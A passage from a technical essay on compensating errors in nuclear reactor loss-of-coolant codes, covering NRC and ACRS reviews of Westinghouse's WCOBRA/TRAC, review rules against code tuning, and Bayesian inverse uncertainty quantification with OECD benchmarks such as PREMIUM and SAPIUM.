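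The same problem affected the choice of other data. In January 1996, a subcommittee of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), which advises the NRC, questioned the calculation of a FLECHT-SEASET test with a high flooding rate of 6.1 inches (15.5 cm) per second, and members suspected compensating errors. By the following month, Westinghouse had removed the test from the data for m, which made the method slightly more conservative. Removing a test after seeing the result is a form of selection, even when it makes the method more conservative, and it did not correct any errors in the code.

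Westinghouse handled a discrepancy in test 619 of Japan's Slab Core Test Facility better. In the calculation, the rods began to cool almost at once, but in the test they first heated up for about 10 seconds. Westinghouse's model injected the emergency water at a different place from the experiment, so the water reached the core warmer and produced steam and droplets too early. When Westinghouse lowered the initial water temperature to the measured value, the model reproduced a short heat-up. This adjustment had independent support because Westinghouse took the temperature from a measurement, not from the cladding result it was trying to explain.

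### Products that came out right

Two of the offsetting pairs resemble the worked example, in which errors in two factors leave their product unchanged. The condensation rate depends on the contact area between steam and water multiplied by a heat transfer coefficient. In tests at Northwestern University, WCOBRA/TRAC overestimated the area in pipes and underestimated the coefficient.

The reviewers accepted this pair of errors because the code calculated about the right overall condensation for full-scale tests at the Upper Plenum Test Facility. It also calculated water temperatures adequately for those tests and for mixing tests at one-third scale, which is reasonable evidence that the errors continue to cancel as the size changes. The tests did not go down to the lowest emergency water temperature expected in a plant, but the reviewers thought colder water would introduce no new phenomena.

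In LOFT tests L2-3 and L2-5, the calculated mass flow in the hot leg of the broken loop was good, but the density was too low and the velocity too high. The mass flow W through a pipe of area A is

$$W=\rho u A$$

where ρ is the density of the mixture and u its velocity. The volume leaving each second is W/ρ, so it was too large even though the mass flow was right. In L2-3, the calculated pressure consequently fell too fast and the accumulators started early. The errors cancelled in one output but not in others.

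Westinghouse attributed this to LOFT's upper plenum, the space above the core. The core plate is about 6 feet from the hot leg there, compared with 3 feet in a plant, and the model's cells could not show accurately where the water collected. The reviewers did not consider the error serious because LOFT is not typical in this respect and because the method varies the break flow in its uncertainty calculation.

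The case against compensating errors in L2-3 is weaker than the good PCT agreement suggests, because nobody measured the flow inside LOFT's core. Westinghouse inferred from the good agreement between calculated and measured pipe flows that the calculated core flow was right, and from the good PCT agreement that the heat transfer was right too. The first inference requires the code to calculate the right amount of water stored between the core and the pipes, but in this test it misplaced water in the upper plenum. The pipe flow comparison therefore makes a large error in core flow unlikely but does not rule out a smaller one.

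In L2-5 the calculated PCT was too low. The code overestimated the flow through the core, first upward and then downward, and both errors cooled the rods too much. The reviewers therefore found no significant compensation in this test.

### Correction factors in place of better models

Fineman and colleagues are most critical of the model of cooling by steam and droplets high in the core. The code used a single average droplet size at each location, although droplet sizes in real flows vary widely. It based its model of cooling by droplets that touch the wall on experiments with nitrogen in narrow tubes, whereas droplets in a rod bundle can flow around the rods. Its relation for heat transfer from steam to droplets came from tests with only slightly superheated steam.

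In one study, Westinghouse made the droplets 36 percent larger. The steam became about 75 °F (42 K) hotter, but the PCT hardly changed. It seemed insensitive to droplet size partly because the model also assumed that larger droplets improve heat transfer from the wall to the steam, which offset the effect of the hotter steam. The reviewers doubted this assumption. Experiments show that the improvement decreases for large droplets, which tend to travel through the middle of the channel.

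The number of droplets also depended strongly on cell size. Smaller cells each produced less steam and lifted much less water, so Westinghouse could use only about 14 cells along the height of the core. It therefore could not do the usual check of adding cells until the answer stops changing. Any value of m derived with these cells also corrects for their size and may be wrong if the core is divided differently.

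The reviewers also found a problem with m. In the FLECHT tests, hot rods lost some heat by radiating to cooler rods and tubes nearby, which the code did not model. As an invented example, if the measured heat transfer coefficient is 100 W/m²K, including 15 from radiation, and the code calculates 110 for steam and droplets, then m is 100/110, or 0.91. Subtracting the radiation from the measured value gives 85/110, or 0.77. Using 0.91 would attribute the radiative cooling to steam and droplets, and radiation increases much more steeply with temperature than their cooling does.

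Westinghouse added a second factor to remove radiation's contribution to the heat transfer, and the median combined correction was below 0.90. The data were too limited for a thorough analysis. The reviewers calculated that radiation could supply up to 30 percent of the heat transfer from some rods, and they expected the average to be 10 to 15 percent.

Despite these criticisms, they recommended accepting the model. They reasoned that m corrects the total heat transfer even if the individual parts are wrong, and that no accurate model of all the processes existed. They also expected plants to flood faster than the slow tests that supplied m. The difference may be small, because the NRC's later plan for RBHT gave typical flooding rates in reactor calculations as 2.54 cm/s or less after the initial surge, and two of the FLECHT-SEASET tests in Westinghouse's study had rates of about 2.1 and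 2.5 cm/s.

A correction factor can be adequate if the plant has the same mixture of errors as the tests. If the mixture changes, the factor may be wrong. Improving only one part of the model can change the mixture, so the reviewers recommended that the NRC review the entire model if Westinghouse changed any part of it.

The reviewers were more lenient about a known error in the wall friction factor. Westinghouse reran one FLECHT-SEASET test with the correct factor and found little change in the peak cladding temperature and slightly later quenching. It proposed to correct the code when other changes became necessary, and the reviewers agreed that the effect was small.

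The reviewers were stricter about nitrogen from the emptied accumulators. WCOBRA/TRAC calculated that the gas would push water into the core and abruptly lower the cladding temperature, but they found too little evidence for this. In an experiment at the Achilles facility, the temperature first fell by about 90 °F (50 K). The extra steam then drove water out of the core, and the cladding heated up by 300 °F (167 K). The method they recommended for approval included only the harmful effects of nitrogen.

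Fineman and colleagues concluded either that the code had no serious compensating errors or that Westinghouse had accounted for them in the uncertainty calculation. They recommended approval for large breaks in Westinghouse's three- and four-loop plants with emergency injection into the cold legs. They did not review small breaks or long-term cooling. Westinghouse also agreed not to change the flow resistance of the broken cold-leg nozzle from plant to plant, so analysts could not tune it.

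### A wrong cell height

Westinghouse later found an error in WCOBRA/TRAC, which divides the reactor vessel into stacks of cells with sideways connections between neighboring stacks. To calculate wall friction and the drag between steam and water in these connections, the code used the first cell's height at every level instead of each cell's own height. The error does no harm if all the cells in a stack are equally tall, so it can affect some plants and not others.

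Galembush (1999) reported in *1998 Annual Notification of Changes to the Westinghouse Small Break LOCA* that correcting the error did not change the peak cladding temperature at the 95 percent probability level in plants where the core does not heat up significantly after water starts to boil in the downcomer. In plants where a late heat-up can occur, the correction raised the first reflood peak by 56 °F (31 K) and lowered the second by 4 °F (2 K).

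The correction could also have changed the uncertainties, because Westinghouse had derived them from test comparisons. If those comparisons contained the drag error, factors such as m might have partly compensated for it, and correcting the code alone would have left that compensation in place. Westinghouse considered this and determined that the uncertainty ranges did not need to change.

One explanation is that the tests were much less sensitive to this error than some plants were, so good agreement with the tests provided little protection against it. Another is that the test results changed, but too little to matter within the existing ranges. Galembush gives no before-and-after results for individual tests, which would help distinguish these explanations.

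For a related method, used for plants that inject emergency water above the core, Westinghouse did rerun some of the tests with the latest version of the code. The changes in bias and uncertainty were negligible. This is more direct evidence about the uncertainties, but it covers a different method and only some of the tests.

Part of such a correction may also not show in a plant's summary figure, because Westinghouse said it would report the limiting PCT. If the second peak is higher and remains so after the correction, the plant's reported PCT falls by 4 °F even though the first peak rises by 56 °F. A 56 °F rise would exceed the NRC's 50 °F threshold for a significant error if it applied to the limiting peak.

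### What the successor method discloses

Westinghouse has since developed FULL SPECTRUM LOCA, a method that covers small, intermediate and large breaks with a newer version of the code. *Adaptation of the FULL SPECTRUM LOCA (FSLOCA) Evaluation Methodology* (Kobelak, Barber and colleagues, 2024) reports that dozens of operating reactor units have adopted it. The main report on the method, *Realistic LOCA Evaluation Methodology Applied to the Full Spectrum of Break Sizes* (Kobelak, Ohkawa and colleagues, 2016), includes a section on compensating errors for three- and four-loop plants.

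Westinghouse's *Extension of FULL SPECTRUM LOCA (FSLOCA) Evaluation Methodology* (2021) extends that assessment to two-loop plants, where emergency water also enters above the core. The public version lists the main tests as General Electric experiments on water draining against rising steam, CCTF tests 72 and 76, and Upper Plenum Test Facility test 20. It reports that the calculated drainage responded to changes as physically expected, that the results were consistent with one another, and that Westinghouse identified no significant compensating errors.

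Most of the evidence for this conclusion is blanked out as proprietary. The deletions cover the headings of the three areas Westinghouse examined, most of the findings and many of the figures. Westinghouse also ran sensitivity studies on a model of the R. E. Ginna plant in New York, but the public text omits even the description of how large the effect on the PCT was. The text also mentions an issue that the earlier method had "addressed", but both the issue and the remedy are deleted.

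Because of the deletions, outsiders cannot tell whether Westinghouse removed the offsetting errors found in 1996, corrected for them again or found different ones. The public report on the older method did name the errors and give the reasons for accepting them. The deletions don't indicate that the new assessment is poor, since the NRC's staff can review the full version. Westinghouse is also seeking to extend the method to reactors of another design. In December 2025 the NRC released the company's application, *Extension of FULL SPECTRUM LOCA (FSLOCA) Evaluation Methodology to Combustion Engineering* (2025).

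### The advisory committee's letter of 2001

*Issues Associated With Industry-Developed Thermal-Hydraulic Codes* (2001), a letter from the ACRS to the NRC's chairman, describes weaknesses shared by several best-estimate codes that the committee had reviewed. It does not name the codes. The committee explained that when developers have no established model for a component, they may make an estimate from an idealized picture of the flow. Without a separate test of that estimate, a reviewer can judge it only by the code's apparent success at a global level, which may come from compensating errors.

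The letter gives flow patterns as an example. A code uses a map to decide whether steam and water form bubbles, a film on the wall or droplets, and this determines which closure relations apply. Most of these maps come from long straight pipes. The committee found little record of anyone measuring flow patterns in rod bundles, downcomers or the upper and lower parts of a vessel and comparing them with a code.

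Even the conservation equations, which should be the most reliable part of a code, were in doubt. Novak Zuber, a consultant to the committee, told it that he had reviewed RELAP4 in 1974 and concluded its momentum equation was incorrect. According to the letter, nobody corrected the equation at the time because the error appeared to have little effect on the PCT in a large-break LOCA. Developers then spent decades adding correlations without re-examining the basic equations, while analysts began using the codes for other purposes.

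Leaving the equation unchanged may have been reasonable for large breaks, but a small effect on one output in one kind of accident is weak evidence of a small effect on other outputs or in other accidents. Several codes also descend from the RELAP series, so the NRC's check of a company's code may be less independent if the NRC compares it with one of its own codes that uses the same assumptions.

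In one of the committee's examples, on small breaks, analysts had to change the friction between steam and water by a factor of five from the code's usual value to reproduce how far bubbles swelled the water in an experiment. This affected the PCT less than the size of the change might suggest, but the committee warned that it could matter a great deal if the safety criterion required boiling water to cover the whole core.

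The height of the steam-water mixture shows why. If the water without any bubbles would stand at height L_c and the average void fraction is α, the height of the mixture in a vessel of constant cross-section is

$$L_m=\frac{L_c}{1-\alpha}$$

In another example with invented numbers, a core is 3.66 m high and has enough water to fill 2.5 m of it. At a void fraction of 0.30, the mixture reaches 3.57 m and leaves the top of the core uncovered, while at 0.35 it reaches 3.85 m and covers the whole core. The difference might barely affect the PCT, because the uncovered part is short and usually produces little power, but it determines whether the core stays covered.

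### The case for using imperfect codes

In the same letter, the ACRS defended the use of the codes, writing that they had proved adequate for regulation when analysts applied suitable conservatism and judgment and the NRC's staff examined them extensively. It did not ask for more detail than a problem needs, since engineers often have to choose among imperfect but adequate models. It was concerned that companies wanted to reduce the conservatism, for example to raise the power of their plants, and would then need more accurate predictions.

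Some outputs really are insensitive to detail. Once the water level has dropped in a small-break LOCA, the committee compared the reactor to a pot of boiling water with steam escaping through a small hole. If the water is already at its boiling point, the rate at which it produces steam is approximately

$$W_g=\frac{Q}{i_g-i_f}$$

where Q is the heating power and i_g − i_f is the heat needed to evaporate a kilogram of water. The friction between steam and water does not appear in this equation, so even a fivefold error in it would not directly change the result. A simple model can therefore succeed without any errors cancelling.

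An analyst needs a physical reason of this kind before dismissing an error as unimportant. A sensitivity study alone can mislead, as Westinghouse's study of droplet size shows.

The committee wanted the NRC to investigate when, how and why codes give reasonable results despite their many simplifications. It suggested running the codes with different forms of the momentum equation and with approximate terms doubled or halved. Such a study could help distinguish outputs that are insensitive to an error from outputs that are right because errors cancel, if it also changed several terms together.

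The ACRS also called the comparison of codes with data one of the weakest links in the NRC's reviews. Some applicants had supplied few comparisons or none. Others had used a small group of results from one LOFT test without explaining why they chose that test or left out other available data. NRC staff had begun to obtain and run companies' codes themselves only in the previous two years. Before that, it was slow and sometimes frustrating to find out how a code behaved outside the cases its developer had selected. The Idaho reviewers of WCOBRA/TRAC had likewise worked from information that Westinghouse provided.

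### Which forms of tuning the rules block

The NRC issued its review plan in December 2005 as section 15.0.2 of the Standard Review Plan. Regulatory Guide 1.203 contains the corresponding guidance for applicants. The ACRS had commented on drafts of both and found that the draft guide left too much room for interpretation. Under the final review plan, applicants should explain why they chose each test, state the criteria for success and support those criteria with quantitative analysis whenever possible.

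In a 2026 filing, NRC staff still listed both documents as guidance for reviewing analysis methods, but this does not show whether the NRC has revised either one.

The main rules in section 15.0.2 each make some forms of tuning harder, but all of them leave gaps.

| Rule | What it blocks | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Use one frozen version for every test | Changing a model to suit each test | Tuning to the whole set of tests before freezing the code |
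| Use the same options in tests and plant calculations | Choosing an option to match a test, then a different one for the plant | Carrying a fitted option over to the plant |
| Compare all important measured variables | Relying on a good PCT when the measured void fraction disagrees | Offsetting errors in quantities that nobody measured |
| Use separate-effects tests as well as integral tests | Justifying a model only by its effect on the PCT in an integral test | Fitting a model to the same separate-effects tests used to assess it |
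| Explain the choice of tests | Showing only the tests that a code matches, without giving a reason | Selecting tests whose results the developer already knows |

The rule about options would make some adjustments in the LOFT calculations harder to defend. An analyst who raised the cross-flow resistance in the downcomer to improve a match would have to use the same modeling approach for the plant and justify it there. The NRC also wants the user manual to specify the options for each kind of accident. Either the code should stop if the user enters an unacceptable value, or an independent reviewer should check the input. NRC reviewers are to confirm that options are appropriate and not there "merely for code tuning", which they can do only if the applicant has recorded why it chose them.

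Comparing all the measured variables exposed the density and velocity errors in LOFT, but it could not settle whether the core flow was right.

In Regulatory Guide 1.157, the NRC explicitly permits one form of tuning. Analysts may use an empirical coefficient if they need one to obtain a reasonable break flow, provided that they quantify its uncertainty. The coefficient can be useful because an error in the break flow would otherwise spread to the rest of the calculation and make other models hard to judge. But it can also compensate for an error in the density of the fluid approaching the break, so analysts should check the density as well as the flow.

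None of the rules in the table requires a blind prediction or a set of tests that the developer has never used. A company could therefore tune its code to all the familiar tests, freeze it, use the same options everywhere and still comply with every rule. Comparing many variables at several scales would make this difficult with badly wrong models, but the code's agreement with the tests would still depend on the tuning.

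The rules are also less strict when a company changes an established method. Under section 15.0.2, a small change to a simple heat transfer or drag relation may not need a full review. The company may instead be able to rerun one group of tests that involve the changed model and another to check that other results have not changed. This is sensible if the other models are sound, but for a model that depends on offsetting errors, the Idaho reviewers' advice to re-examine the whole model is safer.

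## Statistical calibration, and whether fitted models transfer to new tests

Westinghouse fitted its correction factor for reflood cooling and took the factor's range from the scatter among tests. Statistical methods called inverse uncertainty quantification do something similar for several closure relations at once. They infer plausible ranges for a model's uncertain parameters from measured outputs. A conventional uncertainty analysis instead starts with assumed ranges for the parameters and calculates a range for the PCT. *A Comprehensive Survey of Inverse Uncertainty Quantification of Physical Model Parameters* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2021) explains that those assumed ranges have mostly come from expert opinion.

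Wu and colleagues distinguish inverse uncertainty quantification from calibration, in which an analyst adjusts the parameters to reduce disagreement with the data. When a code's errors cancel, it already matches the test, so calibration has nothing to correct, but inverse uncertainty quantification can still show that many other combinations of parameters would match equally well.

### From measurements to a joint distribution

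The analyst first chooses the uncertain parameters, usually multipliers on closure relations. A multiplier of 1 leaves a relation unchanged, while a multiplier of 1.2 on interfacial drag makes the drag 20 percent stronger everywhere. The analyst then uses sensitivity studies to remove the multipliers that hardly affect the measured outputs. Each remaining multiplier gets a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value was before the test. For example, all values between 0 and 3 might be equally plausible.

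Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the data:

$$p(\theta\mid y)\;\propto\;p(y\mid\theta)\;p(\theta)$$

Here θ is a set of multipliers and y the measurements. The posterior distribution, on the left, gives the plausibility of each set after the test. It is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, which is the probability of obtaining these measurements if θ were correct.

To calculate the likelihood, the analyst has to specify why the code and the measurement might differ. Most researchers start from an equation that Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed in 2001:

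$$y_E(x)=y_M(x,\theta)+\delta(x)+\varepsilon$$

In words, measurement = code + model discrepancy + noise. The test conditions, such as pressure and flooding rate, are x. The model discrepancy δ is the error that would remain even with the best possible multipliers, because the equations leave something out or the cells are too coarse. The noise ε is the random error of the instruments. If it follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the likelihood for a single measurement is

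$$p(y\mid\theta)\;\propto\;\exp\left[-\frac{\left(y_E-y_M-\delta\right)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right]$$

A set of multipliers whose prediction is two standard deviations from the measurement has about one-seventh the likelihood of a set whose prediction matches it exactly.

The posterior rarely has a simple formula, so analysts explore it with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through the possible sets of multipliers that visits each region in proportion to its plausibility. According to Wu and colleagues, this typically takes more than 10,000 evaluations, too many for a slow system code. Analysts therefore run the code a limited number of times and use the results to train a surrogate, a fast approximation that predicts the code's output for other multipliers. The surrogate is usually a Gaussian process, which also estimates its own error. The sampling produces thousands of sets of multipliers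 that together represent the joint distribution.

### Compensation as a ridge

In a joint distribution, compensating errors appear as a ridge, a long narrow band of parameter values that fit the data almost equally well. The ridge arises in the earlier example because raising either the closure coefficient A or the liquid fraction by one percent near the match lowers the cladding temperature by 7.7 K. A temperature measurement therefore determines only the sum of the two fractional errors.

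Suppose that before the test the two errors are independent, each with a standard deviation of 20 percent, and that the thermocouple is accurate to 10 K. After the test, the standard deviation of their sum is only 1.3 percent, but their difference keeps its original standard deviation of 28 percent because the test provides no information about it. A plot of one error against the other therefore shows a thin diagonal band from "A too high, liquid too low" to "A too low, liquid too high", with a correlation of −0.996.

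Reporting each parameter separately gives an uncertainty of 14 percent for A and 14 percent for the liquid fraction. Both figures are correct, but they omit the correlation along the ridge. If the two ranges are then sampled independently to predict the same test, the predicted temperature has a standard deviation of about 154 K instead of 10 K, which is wrong but conservative. For an output that depends on the ratio of the two quantities instead of their product, independent sampling understates the uncertainty, giving a standard deviation of 20 percent when the correct value is 28 percent.

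The ridge shows which additional measurement to make. Another temperature reading under similar conditions narrows the band but does not shorten it. A measurement that constrains the liquid fraction to within 5 percent shortens the band, and so constrains A to about 5 percent as well.

### What happens to the model's own error

Many analysts leave out δ, which assumes that the code would be perfect with the right multipliers. The fitted multipliers then compensate for errors in the equations. Suppose the true value of A is 900, but some heat also leaves the rods by a route the code omits, equivalent to 10 W/m²K at any liquid fraction. At a liquid fraction of 0.10, the total heat transfer coefficient is 900 × 0.10 + 10 = 100 W/m²K, and the cladding is at 1,170 K as before. An analyst who fits A without a discrepancy term gets 1,000. More readings at the same conditions only reduce the uncertainty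 around this wrong value, as in O'Hagan's example of the machine with friction.

Including δ creates a different problem, because a change in δ can offset a change in the parameters. An A of 900 with a δ of −86 K fits the measurement exactly, as do an A of 1,000 with a δ of zero and an A of 1,100 with a δ of +70 K. Statisticians call this confounding. The usual remedy is a prior that limits A or δ, but Wu and colleagues point out that analysts rarely know enough to set one accurately. A narrow but wrong prior can produce what they call "fake identifiability", in which the data seem to have determined a parameter when its value came mostly from the prior.

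Even the correct parameter does not guarantee a good prediction under other conditions. At a liquid fraction of 0.20, the true cladding temperature in this example is 805 K. The wrong A of 1,000 with no discrepancy gives 785 K. The correct A of 900 gives 742 K, which is further off, because the discrepancy of −86 K was carried over unchanged even though it depends on the conditions.

Analysts also need to estimate δ, which they cannot observe directly. In one common approach, they run the code with its nominal parameter values, subtract the results from some of the measurements, and treat the differences as samples of δ. They use the other measurements to infer the parameters. But if compensating errors cancel at the nominal values, the differences are close to zero, and the analyst will wrongly conclude that the code has almost no discrepancy.

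There is still evidence for including the term. Wu and colleagues describe a study of TRACE in which it prevented the parameters from overfitting the void fraction data. They also cite work on friction in the French code FLICA4, where a learned discrepancy substantially improved predictions for new conditions. The correction in that study shrank as conditions moved away from the data, which is a sensible precaution. However, its derivation assumed that the output was linear in the parameters.

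Instrument errors can enter the parameters in the same way. In another study in the survey, Borowiec and Kozlowski used biased measurements and obtained parameter distributions that they could not extrapolate to other test conditions. The noise term normally has a mean of zero, so it cannot represent the error of a thermocouple that always reads low.

### Letting the parameters vary from test to test

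A closure relation may be slightly too strong in one test and slightly too weak in another. France's CEA built its CIRCÉ method around this idea. Its users assume that the relation's multiplier follows a normal distribution across measurements, rather than having a single true value, and they estimate its mean and standard deviation.

CIRCÉ also assumes that each output responds linearly to each parameter. If the mean errors are zero and the parameters vary independently, the variance of the differences between measurement and code is

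$$\mathrm{Var}(y_E-y_M)=\sigma_\varepsilon^2+\sum_i s_i^2\,\sigma_i^2$$

where σ_ε is the measurement uncertainty, sᵢ the sensitivity to parameter i and σᵢ that parameter's standard deviation. Suppose the differences have a standard deviation of 50 K, the measurements are accurate to 10 K, and a one percent change in a single parameter moves the temperature by 7.7 K. The parameter's standard deviation is then √(50² − 10²)/7.7, or 6.4 percent.

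With two parameters of equal sensitivity, the same data determine only the sum of the squares of their standard deviations. These could be 6.4 and 0 percent, or 4.5 percent each. The calculation fails when sensitivities are proportional, and Wu and colleagues report that CIRCÉ tends to assign the uncertainty to the most influential parameter. Its developers recommend using it for no more than three parameters at a time. CIRCÉ treats the parameters as independent, so it cannot represent a ridge. Damblin and Gaillard, also at CEA, later produced a Bayesian version that drops the linear assumption but still treats the parameters as independent and leaves out δ.

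Hierarchical models give each test its own set of multipliers, all drawn from a common distribution. The common distribution keeps the individual values close to one another, so one odd test cannot dominate the fit. Wang, Wu and Kozlowski (2023), in *Inverse Uncertainty Quantification by Hierarchical Bayesian Modeling*, first tried this on artificial data with 100 groups of five observations, each group having its own values of three parameters. The hierarchical model recovered the distributions they had used to generate the data, while a model with one set of values for all groups did not. This trial favored the hierarchical model because the data had exactly the structure it assumes.

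Wang and colleagues then fitted multipliers in TRACE to steady void fractions from a Japanese rod bundle built to represent a boiling water reactor. The data covered 86 test cases with measurements at four heights, and screening left four multipliers, including those for wall drag and interfacial drag. When they split the cases randomly into halves, the ordinary fit gave noticeably different multipliers for each half, while those from the hierarchical fit varied much less between halves.

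Consistent results across the two halves of the data are useful, but both halves came from one assembly in one facility. If TRACE has an error that affects every case in the same way, both fits will absorb it and still agree. Wang and colleagues saw no obvious discrepancy between TRACE and the measurements, and left a discrepancy term for future work. The fitted multipliers reduced the mean absolute error in void fraction at three of the four heights, but increased it from 1.19 to 1.60 percent at the second height.

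The multipliers are also correlated in their joint distribution. The multiplier for boiling heat transfer rises with the one for heat transfer to liquid water, and falls as the multiplier for wall drag rises. For later use, however, Wang and colleagues summarized the results as four separate normal distributions, which leave out these correlations. The distribution for interfacial drag, for example, has a mean of 1.26 and a standard deviation of 0.15. They drew the samples for their own check from these separate distributions.

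### BEMUSE and the spread between analysts

International exercises show how much these choices matter. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's good-practice guide, *SAPIUM* (2023), reviews several. The BEMUSE program, which began in January 2004, compared conventional uncertainty analyses, in which participants supplied the input ranges themselves. They first analyzed LOFT test L2-5, whose results were already known, and later a large-break LOCA at Zion, a commercial plant in Illinois.

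Most participants assigned a range to each uncertain input and ran their code many times with random values. They used Wilks' formula to determine how many runs they needed. With 59 runs, for example, the chance that every result falls below the 95th percentile of the output is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 5 percent. The highest result therefore bounds that percentile with 95 percent confidence. But this confidence level accounts only for the random sampling. If the ranges are too narrow or the code has a discrepancy, the bound can be badly wrong even though the stated confidence is the same. Other participants extrapolated their code's errors in earlier integral tests, so they did not need input ranges.

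The NEA compares ten sets of uncertainty bands for the cladding temperature in L2-5 with bands from an earlier exercise on a small break in a Japanese test facility. The widths differed greatly between participants in the earlier exercise, in 1995, and the spread was no smaller for L2-5 in 2006, although many participants were using nearly the same statistical method and some the same code. The NEA attributes the differences partly to how participants chose the inputs and their ranges. Some had specified few important parameters, or had used judgment to give important ones very narrow ranges.

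A code with compensating errors and input ranges that are too narrow would produce a narrow uncertainty band around a well-matched PCT. BEMUSE was not designed to detect this combination, but its final report concluded that the input ranges needed a better basis.

### PREMIUM: fitted to FEBA, tried on PERICLES

The NEA organized the PREMIUM benchmark between 2012 and 2015 to test methods for deriving the ranges from data. Sixteen organizations from 11 countries took part, using eight codes, including TRACE, RELAP5, CATHARE and ATHLET. They chose influential parameters in their reflood models, and most used tests from the German FEBA facility to fit ranges for these parameters. They then ran their codes with these ranges, first for the FEBA tests and then for reflood tests at the French PERICLES facility, without having seen the PERICLES results.

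The predicted bands contained the measurements more often for FEBA than for PERICLES. We would expect this if the fitted parameters had compensated for errors specific to FEBA. The size of the difference depended heavily on the method.

CEA fitted three parameters of CATHARE with CIRCÉ. The resulting bands were fairly narrow and contained the FEBA data, but not the PERICLES data. CEA had also shifted the parameters' central values to improve the fit, and with these values the code predicted the PERICLES cladding temperatures less accurately than before the calibration. Wu and colleagues report the same general pattern for the eight other teams that used CIRCÉ, with the narrowest bands in the benchmark, good coverage of the FEBA data and poor coverage of the PERICLES data.

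The University of Pisa's method, IPREM, gave wider ranges even though its users fitted only one FEBA test. In the university's RELAP5 and CATHARE calculations, the bands contained most of the measurements from FEBA, PERICLES and a British facility, ACHILLES. France's radiation protection institute, IRSN, also obtained wide ranges with its own method. A wide band is more likely to contain the data, but it predicts the temperature less precisely. When applied earlier to other tests, the IRSN method produced a range of 0.1 to 14 for one multiplier, which hardly constrains it.

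IRSN therefore scored the PREMIUM results on two scales, one for how closely the predictions agreed with the measurements and one for how narrow the uncertainty bands were. Both are necessary because an analyst can easily cover all the measurements by widening every range, and a very narrow band can miss them.

### What the failures show about transfer

The calibrated CATHARE calculation is the clearest evidence in PREMIUM that a better fit to one facility can mean a worse prediction for another. It does not show which physical models were wrong. Compensating errors are one explanation, since multipliers that make up for a FEBA-specific error will be wrong where that error is absent. But GRS's ATHLET bands also contained the FEBA data and missed the PERICLES data, and GRS later attributed this mainly to weaknesses in the input data for its PERICLES reference calculation. It also pointed to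 the modeling of dispersed droplets.

PERICLES also involved processes about which FEBA provided no information. Even a good statistical method can't constrain a process that hardly affects the fitting data, so GRS had to add an uncertain input for the relative velocity of steam and water between neighboring channels and set its range by other means.

Alku used CIRCÉ to estimate distributions for multipliers in the APROS code from reflood tests at the Finnish VEERA facility. A Finnish team had already fitted the same multipliers to FEBA tests. According to Wu and colleagues, the distributions from the two facilities either did not overlap or had very different variances. If each multiplier corrected only errors in its own closure relation, the two facilities should give similar values. The disagreement suggests that the multipliers were also correcting for something in the facility or in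 the model of it.

In one encouraging comparison, Freixa and colleagues used RELAP5 with both CIRCÉ and IPREM and obtained noticeably different parameter distributions. Both sets of bands nevertheless contained all the selected measurements and were narrower than the bands from expert judgment. Two different distributions can hardly both describe the parameters correctly, so the agreement in the output is a mild case of compensation.

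The NEA found that the results depended more on the method of quantification than on the code. They also varied with the chosen outputs, parameters and tests, and the range for one parameter depended strongly on which others the analyst fitted together with it. This dependence is expected when two parameters compensate for each other along a ridge. If an analyst fixes one of them, the other will look well determined, but its value will depend on the value chosen for the first.

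### Choosing and weighing the tests

After PREMIUM, the NEA set up the SAPIUM project, which ran from 2017 to 2019, to agree on good practice. Its guide divides the work into 17 steps, and statistical inference, which had received most of the attention in PREMIUM, is step 11. Before that, analysts should state the purpose of the study, rank the important phenomena, assess the available experiments and check that the code and its mesh are suitable.

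Analysts should judge whether each experiment is representative of the problem and whether the set is complete, meaning it covers the physical conditions of interest. They should then decide which experiments to use for fitting and which to keep for validation. Checking the fitted ranges against the experiments used to fit them counts only as confirmation. The distinction is useful because in PREMIUM the confirmation was mostly successful but the validation was not.

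Separate-effects tests are preferred for fitting a closure relation. Where none exists, analysts have to use tests that combine several effects, such as reflood in a rod bundle, and fit several models together. They can use integral tests to check whether the fitted ranges still work when the whole system interacts. The NEA lists how the reduced scale of integral tests affects the fitted uncertainties as an open issue, and it kept its chapter on scaling outside the 17 steps.

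An analyst can combine both types of test in one calculation by adding their log-likelihoods:

$$\log p(\theta\mid y)=\log p(\theta)+\sum_k w_k\,\log p(y_k\mid\theta)+\text{constant}$$

The weight w_k of test k is 1 in an ordinary Bayesian calculation. Suppose a separate-effects test supplies 20 void fraction readings and an integral test supplies 2,000 temperatures. With equal weights and independent errors, the temperatures will dominate the fit, and the parameters will move away from the direct evidence about void fraction if that improves the temperature fit. This amounts to tuning the code to the integral test by statistical means. Reducing the weight of the integral test prevents this, but the right weight depends on how reliable each comparison is. The NEA acknowledges that most available methods hardly take this reliability into account and that analysts still lack a systematic way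 of weighting the data. It also has no practical solution for cases with too few experiments.

The guide recommends quantifying a code's uncertainty without recalibrating the code. PREMIUM supports this, since methods that offered both did better when their users skipped the recalibration. But the recommendation assumes that the code has already been verified and validated. If earlier developers achieved agreement through compensating errors, keeping the central values preserves those errors and centers the uncertainty ranges on the wrong values. The ranges would then need to be wide enough to include the correct values, but the fit to the data would give an analyst no reason to widen them.

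The NEA report does not apply the full procedure to a real case. It recommends demonstration exercises that start simple and become more complex. The follow-up project is called ATRIUM.

### Does the whole time history narrow the ambiguity?

A test produces temperature data over minutes or hours, and fitting only the peak temperature discards most of it. Fitting the whole temperature history should help if the parameters affect the output in different proportions at different times.

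Yao, Yee and Lien (2026) tested this in *A differentiable PCA–GPR surrogate framework for full-transient Bayesian inverse uncertainty quantification*. They used data from NACIE, an Italian loop about nine meters high in which heat alone circulates molten lead-bismuth. The experiment was an integral test, but for a different type of reactor and without a pipe break. The heater was switched on, ran for over an hour and was shut down, while instruments recorded temperatures at several points.

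A single calculation with the commercial code Flownex SE took 6 to 15 minutes. A surrogate model was trained on 720 of 800 runs. Each run produced 10,000 numbers (five outputs at 2,000 times), but these varied together so closely that five patterns captured more than 99 percent of the variation. The surrogate only had to predict how much of each pattern to use. It cut the processor time for the inference from 332 hours to about 0.1, and the resulting distributions closely matched those from the full code.

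Yao and colleagues fitted four physical parameters. The table compares their uncertainty before and after the fit, using the results from the full code. The "before" values come from the allowed ranges, within which every value was equally plausible.

| Parameter | Allowed range | Standard deviation before | Standard deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in heater power | −2.5 to 2.5 kW | 1.44 | 1.24 |
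| Flow resistance coefficient | 200,000 to 500,000 | 87,000 | 16,000 |
| Heat loss coefficient | 1 to 20 W/m²K | 5.5 | 1.3 |
| Conductivity of the powder gap in the heat exchanger | 1.5 to 6.5 W/mK | 1.44 | 0.10 |

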